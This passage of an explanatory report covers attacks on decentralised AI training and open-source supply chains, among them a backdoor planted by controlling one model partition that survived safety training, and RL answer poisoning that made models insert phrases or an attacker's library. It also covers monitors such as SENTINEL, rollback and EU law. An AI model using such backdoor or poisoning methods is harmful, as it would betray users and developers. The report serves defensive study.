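Many volunteers' machines can't hold a large model, so some systems give each machine a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes the intermediate result to the next, and corrections later travel back through the machines in reverse order.

This makes combining rules much less useful, because a worker's false result enters another worker's calculation before anyone can compare it with other updates. The second worker may then produce strange results too, and appear malicious despite being honest.

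*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, describes a system that places trusted machines between the stages to monitor the signals passing through. The system flags a worker whose signals differ too much from the recent average. It bans a worker immediately for a very large deviation, but smaller ones have to accumulate first, because honest workers sometimes produce odd results. When the system flags a worker, it also alerts the later stages so that it doesn't wrongly flag honest workers there.

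SENTINEL does not rely on random checks because some attacks can ruin a run within a few steps. In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters and networks of up to 176 workers, it caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. That is a reasonable priority for preventing sabotage, since the weak attacks did less damage to the model's performance. The design assumes that honest workers handle the first and last stages, that fewer than half the workers at any stage are malicious, and that everyone is honest for a short period at the start of the run.

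An attack that barely affects performance may still be dangerous. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a 1-billion-parameter language model into four parts and gave an attacker control of one. The attacker never saw the training text or the finished answers, but still planted a backdoor during the model's training on finance.

When a harmful request included the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80 to 6 per cent. The model's error on its finance task hardly changed, so an organiser who watched only that number would have thought training was going normally. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of harmful requests. The experiment used one small model in a laboratory, and the attacker knew exactly how the researchers had divided it, but it shows that controlling a single part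 of a model can be enough to insert a backdoor.

### Correct answers with something added

The risk of a backdoor remains when outsiders generate answers instead of updates. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied reinforcement learning in which several participants share their answers and each trains a model on all of them. A program rewards an answer if its format and final result are correct, without judging every sentence in between.

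An attacker can therefore submit a correct solution with something unwanted in the middle. The solution earns the full reward, and training makes everything in it more likely, including the unwanted part. In most of the experiments, one of four participants was malicious. Within about 40 rounds, the honest participants' models learned to insert a meaningless phrase almost every time. In a coding task, they learned to use a software library chosen by the attacker in more than half of their answers. If the attacker later made that library malicious, this could lead to a supply-chain attack.

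The researchers tested two defences. One measures how likely the project's own model would be to write the submitted text, and works best if everyone uses the same model. The other uses a second language model to judge the answers. Together, they stopped every attack except one that trained models to give correct but needlessly long answers, which makes the models more expensive to run. A limit on answer length would help, but a limit that suits easy problems may cut off honest contributors' answers to hard ones.

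INTELLECT-2 also checked how likely its model was to have written each answer, mainly to catch people using a model that takes less compute to run. The check might not have been sensitive enough to stop this kind of attack, because an answer can come almost entirely from the right model and still contain one planted sentence.

### Matching checks to attackers

People who cheat for payment want credit for work they haven't done, and usually don't want to harm the model. Saboteurs want the training run to fail, while someone planting a backdoor wants it to succeed and may do a lot of useful work.

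| Check | Cheating for payment | Sabotage | Planting a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum | Misses copied updates | Stops a few extreme updates | Can miss small changes that many workers make together |
| Repeating random tasks | Works if the penalty is high enough | Works against long attacks, but may miss a sudden one | Works if the task fixes the data and settings |
| Measuring the effect on errors | Works if each worker has different data | Works once a bad worker's score has fallen | Misses an update that also improves the model |
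| Fingerprinting generated answers | Catches the wrong model | Catches nonsense from another model | May miss an addition to a correct answer |
| Watching signals between workers | Catches some skipped work | Works best against strong attacks | Uncertain, since SENTINEL's designers aimed it at sabotage |

Repeating randomly chosen tasks works best overall, because it tests whether a worker did the assigned calculation and doesn't require anyone to guess what an attack looks like. But it only works if the project specifies every calculation exactly. Gauntlet lets participants use more data or better settings because this can improve the model, so a difference from the standard calculation isn't evidence of cheating. Repetition also doesn't protect against data poisoning, because if the shared data contains a backdoor, an honest checker will repeat the harmful calculation and approve it.

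A small project should probably follow INTELLECT-2's example and give strangers work that trusted machines can check with little computation. It would still need enough trusted computing power to calculate the updates, but during INTELLECT-2's main experiments the outsiders did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted training machines. If strangers have to calculate updates, the project can specify the data for each task, limit the size of each update and repeat a random sample of the calculations. Even if the run appears to go well, the project should test the finished model for backdoors as it would test a model from an unknown publisher.

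### Returning to an earlier model

A project can undo an attack by rolling back, which means returning to a copy of the model saved before the attack and training again from there. Subtracting the false update from the latest model isn't enough, because the honest workers calculated their later updates from a model that already contained it.

Sabotage doesn't always require a rollback. In Gorbunov's tests, the model recovered after the system banned the attackers, much faster than it could have been retrained from scratch. An organiser can compare the expected recovery time with the work lost by rolling back. This works only if the damage is visible, so it doesn't help with a backdoor.

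The project also has to choose how far back to go. The safest choice is a copy from before the attacker's first accepted contribution, since earlier false results may have escaped the checks. Suppose an attacker joined on day 10 of a run and the project caught them on day 30. Going back to day 10 would mean losing 20 days of work. If the project had kept only the last five days of copies, it would have to start again and lose all 30. If the attacker used sock puppets, the project would have to go back to when the first of those accounts joined, which may be hard to establish.

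INTELLECT-2's relay servers, which sent new weights to the workers, kept only the last five versions. At the reported pace of 22 to 29 minutes per step, this would have covered roughly two hours. That was reasonable for distributing the weights, but a project needs a separate archive for recovery. Each version was about 62 gigabytes, so 40 daily copies would take about 2.5 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Resuming training exactly from a saved version also requires the training program's internal state, which can be several times larger than the weights.

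The project should keep the archive where workers can't write to it, and store a checksum for each copy separately. It also needs a record of which accounts contributed to each round, so it can tell which copies were saved before the attacker joined. Covenant-72B's developers published some of their intermediate versions, which lets outsiders test when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. If an early version reacts to a known trigger, the project has to go back further. But a version can contain the beginnings of a backdoor without reacting to the trigger, so the attacker's joining date is a safer guide than the test.

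## Whether open development is less secure than closed development

A company that trains a model on its own machines with its own staff doesn't have to check updates or pull requests from strangers. This makes closed development look safer, but a company has weaknesses of its own, and outsiders may take longer to notice them.

Publishing code for anyone to read and accepting changes from anyone are separate decisions, though arguments about openness often treat them as one. Most of the security benefits come from publishing the code, while most of the danger from malicious contributors comes from accepting their changes.

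### The case against openness

The case against openness has four premises:

- More people can contribute to an open project.
- Some of those people are malicious.
- Reviewers miss some malicious changes.
- The finished product reaches a lot of users.

More people can propose changes to an open project than to a closed one, but only the project's maintainers can merge them. The employees and contractors with direct access to a large company's code may outnumber an open project's maintainers.

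Malicious people can join companies as well as open projects. Cryptocurrency companies, for example, have unknowingly hired North Korean developers. Many attackers also don't need to contribute anything. Many of the compromises in Valsorda's survey were caused by phishing or exposed tokens, which also work against a company's staff. The survey does support the case against openness in one respect, because most of the attacks on automation used pull requests that a closed project would never have received.

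Even experienced reviewers, such as the Linux kernel's maintainers, sometimes miss flaws. But companies rarely publish how often their own reviewers miss flaws, so it is hard to know whether closed review is any better.

Successful software reaches many users whether or not it is open. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded the malicious updates to SolarWinds's closed product. It also cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on XZ, directly or through other packages. These figures don't show which attack was larger, because the first counts organisations that received malware and the second counts packages that a backdoor might have affected.

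Even if all four premises are true, an open project isn't necessarily less secure, because openness may help people find malicious changes sooner. Suppose a closed project receives one malicious change a year, its reviewers miss 40 per cent of such changes, and those they miss stay hidden for 12 months. The project then averages 4.8 months of exposure for every year of development. If opening the project raised the number of malicious changes to four a year, 1.6 would get through, but the exposure would still be 4.8 months if outsiders found each one after three months. This calculation understates the open project's risk when the malware steals passwords within minutes, because finding it sooner then prevents less of the harm.

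### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that more people can inspect an open product, that outsiders can reproduce a build, and that people disclose flaws sooner.

Linus's law is the saying that every bug is easy to find if enough people look, but people don't necessarily read code just because it is public. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, argue that AI tools have finally made enough people available, because anyone with a chatbot can now search public code for vulnerabilities. The resulting reports were mostly poor at first but improved markedly a few months into 2026.

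More reports of flaws don't automatically make a project safer. A dozen people may find the same flaw with the same tools at about the same time, and the maintainers have to work out which reports are new. Attackers can also use these tools on public code. Closed code makes this harder, unless they have stolen a copy.

Publishing a model's weights helps inspectors less than publishing code does, but it lets outsiders run backdoor detectors that examine the weights. If a company offers its model solely as an online service, outsiders can test only the model's answers.

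A build that outsiders can reproduce helps only if someone checks it, and nobody did this for XZ in time. Almost no one can afford to repeat a large model's training to check it.

Customers of a closed vendor normally have no source code to build from, although a participant in the government meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe had asked for a product's source code and tested it. A small customer would have much less power to insist on this.

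Flaws are harder to hide in open projects because the fixes appear in public code. A closed vendor can fix a flaw quietly or leave it unfixed, and may have legal reasons to disclose little. Participants in the same meeting thought that sharing information about vulnerabilities could expose a company to legal liability, and cited the US financial regulator's case against SolarWinds as an example.

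A public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Log4Shell was a serious flaw in Log4j, a free library that many programs use to record their activity. Enyedi cites measurements showing that attackers were still exploiting it years after it became public in 2021. Early disclosure therefore helps users who update promptly but can harm those who don't.

### Testing both cases on XZ Utils

The XZ Utils case gives both sides some support. Because the project was open, a stranger was able to become a maintainer and plant a backdoor, and another outsider, Andres Freund, was able to find it.

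Freund's first clue was a slow login, which a user of a closed system could also have noticed. That user would normally have had to report the problem to the vendor and wait, but Freund could investigate without the maintainers' help. After he published his warning, other people could check it and review everything else Jia Tan had contributed.

The case is much weaker evidence that openness leads people to suspect a problem in the first place, since Freund found the backdoor by chance. The attack also relied on a script that was missing from the public repository, so the project was less open than it seemed.

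### What outsiders can't see in closed software

Closed products usually contain open packages, so a company that refuses all outside contributions still runs outsiders' code. If it trains models with PyTorch or calls them through LiteLLM, a malicious release of that package can reach the company as easily as it reaches a volunteer project.

A software vendor's customers may not know which packages they depend on. Hamer and colleagues report that US agencies ask vendors for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Some vendors have claimed that they can't provide one, supplied a partial list, or said only that the product contains open-source software. When a package turns out to be malicious, these vendors' customers may have to wait to hear whether it affects them. Vendors also sign forms confirming that they develop software securely, but participants pointed out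 that software developed securely can still be dangerous.

Closed development has some security advantages. An employer can check its employees' identities, require them all to use hardware login keys, and pay someone to respond to attacks at night. It also doesn't have to run strangers' code on its build machines. An open project with enough money could take most of these precautions with its maintainers, but it would still have to run strangers' code to test it.

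Incident counts can't currently show which approach is safer. A fair comparison would need the number of compromises per project for open and closed projects of similar size and importance, and would have to allow for undiscovered attacks. Valsorda's survey covers only open-source software, and closed companies often keep their incidents private, so open projects may look worse only because more of their failures are visible.

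### Bostrom's wider trade-off

In 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early account of the wider trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He focused mainly on publishing code and research, and asked how this would affect two problems with very advanced AI: making the AI do what its designers intend, and making sure that the people who control it use it for the common good.

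Bostrom worried mainly about competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A leading team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. A team might also reject a safety measure that made its system much slower.

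Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thought outsiders might be especially useful here, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, which they can measure more objectively. A milder concern than sabotage is that a group that is unusually careful about safety could lose some of that focus by admitting "less-conscientious outsiders".

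Since 2017, outsiders have found safety problems that a project's own members might have missed, such as the malicious code from the AI Security Institute's test agent. This help also creates work for the project, as Aniszczyk and colleagues show in their account of duplicate reports.

Bostrom also warned that developers who share code may end up with the same flaws. He was thinking of flaws in the methods for controlling AI, but XZ and Log4j are examples of shared flaws in ordinary software.

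None of these incidents tests Bostrom's argument about competition, which depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and whether it would use its lead to work on safety. Refusing outside contributions would do little to protect that lead if the developer still published its code and research.

Bostrom favoured being open about safety methods, goals and governance, and letting outsiders contribute to safety work where this doesn't reveal too much else. A project could also start open and close later, when secrecy matters more. But a project that might close later can't credibly promise to share the benefits of its most advanced AI.

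### Middle arrangements

A project can keep some of the benefits of openness without giving outsiders much control.

| Arrangement | What it helps to prevent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Public code, but only staff can write or merge changes | Malicious pull requests | Outside fixes, and newcomers who might become maintainers |
| Anyone can propose changes, but few people can release them | A new or careless maintainer publishing malware | Speed, and spare people when the release team is away |
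| Newcomers get access to sensitive parts in stages | Quick theft of unreleased weights or reports of unfixed flaws | Independent checks on those parts |
| Users install only modules that a trusted group has certified | Lookalikes and unreviewed releases | Choice, and quick access to new versions |

Publishing the code but letting only employees merge changes suits companies that can pay for all the development themselves. Most open language models already work roughly this way. Outsiders can report problems but can't fix them in the official version. An attacker who steals an employee's account can still change the product.

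Restricted release rights are probably the best choice for most community projects, because they put the strictest control on the step that reaches every user. They inconvenience outside contributors very little. However, the small release team becomes a more valuable target, and people will be tempted to relax the rules to publish faster, as LiteLLM did before its October attack.

Staged access limits what an attacker can steal or damage soon after joining. It is less effective against somebody as patient as Jia Tan, who earned each new permission. It also means that only people with full access can check the most sensitive parts, so there should be at least two of them, willing to challenge each other.

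Enyedi proposes certified modules for software that AI agents assemble from existing parts. Human reviewers and automated tools would check each module and record its origin, and agents would build only from approved modules. Microsoft already maintains a curated collection of modules for setting up its cloud services, so the general approach is workable. Enyedi hasn't shown that certification would stop more attacks than an ordinary registry. It also takes a lot of work, and an attacker who fooled the certifiers would reach users who had been told to trust the module.

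### Who pays for security

Volunteers such as Lasse Collin do much of the work. Foundations provide shared services and some staff, but the staff teams can be very small, like the one that handles malware reports at PyPI.

Companies that use open software often contribute to it, especially when they benefit directly. For example, the hardware companies that lend vLLM testing machines help ensure that vLLM works on their products. A small compression library has no obvious sponsor of this kind, even if far more software depends on it.

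AI tools add another cost. Aniszczyk and colleagues note that employers, sponsors, grants or donations sometimes pay for them, but that some developers can't afford them. One badly planned task can use up a whole budget. A company that wants to help a small project might do more good by paying an experienced developer to review its releases than by sending it another list of possible flaws.

### Who answers for security under EU law

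The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware products that connect to a device or network. It divides responsibility according to who controls the software and who makes money from it.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Someone who supplies code but doesn't control releases | None | None |
| Individual maintainer | A person who publishes software without making money from it | None | None |
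| Steward | An organisation that supports free software intended for commercial use | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some attacks | 11 December 2027, on the most natural reading |
| Manufacturer | A person or organisation that sells software or a product containing it | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturer | As above | Assess risks, check components and fix vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |

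The exact boundaries depend partly on guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026, which isn't legally binding but explains how the Commission reads the law. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a maintainer can ask for donations without becoming a manufacturer, even if the donations exceed the project's costs. The maintainer does become a manufacturer if a donation is in effect the price of getting the software. Offering optional paid support doesn't make somebody a manufacturer.

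Under the law, a company that sells one version of its software and gives another away is a manufacturer of the paid version and a steward of the free one. This could apply to the company behind LiteLLM if it supplies paid software for customers to run themselves. The law usually doesn't cover software that users can only access over the internet.

A project that shows its source code only to selected people may lose the lighter treatment, because the law counts software as free and open-source only if its source is public. Projects considering staged access therefore risk losing that treatment for any part they release to users.

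#### Stewards

Stewards include some foundations and businesses that publish free software. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that hosting a project's code or managing its development can count as support. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for developing it, such as a break-in on a build server. The European Commission says stewards can't receive administrative fines under the law.

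Sources disagree about when stewards must start reporting. TechTarget gives the manufacturers' date, 11 September 2026. But Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) brings forward only the manufacturers' reporting article and the rules on the bodies that assess products. The stewards' duties are in a different article, which starts on 11 December 2027 according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*. The wording supports the later date, but a foundation should get legal advice before relying on it.

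#### Manufacturers

A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and 72 hours to send a full notification. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For other severe incidents, the deadline is a month. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) says these rules also cover products already on the EU market.

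The reporting rules cover both open and closed products if somebody sells them. If the authorities publish totals for each kind, they could provide some of the missing data on which is attacked more often. The reports won't include attacks that nobody notices or free projects that the law doesn't cover.

A company that builds an open package into its product has to check the package with due care and make sure its own product meets the law's requirements, but it doesn't become responsible for making the package itself comply. This puts most of the legal responsibility on companies that profit from open software. They now have a stronger reason to pay for its maintenance, but the law doesn't require them to.

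#### Preparing for 2027

Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66 per cent of open source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unprepared for it. According to Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, as of mid-September the EU had published none of the harmonised technical standards that companies could use to show that they comply, and had no scheme for certifying the security of free software. Further standards are expected on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties begin, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* timeline.

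Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* explains that the law defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A program such as vLLM clearly fits this definition, but a file of weights published by itself might not. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the law relates to the EU's AI Act. Until then, an organisation that sells model files in the EU should ask a lawyer whether the reporting duties already apply to it.
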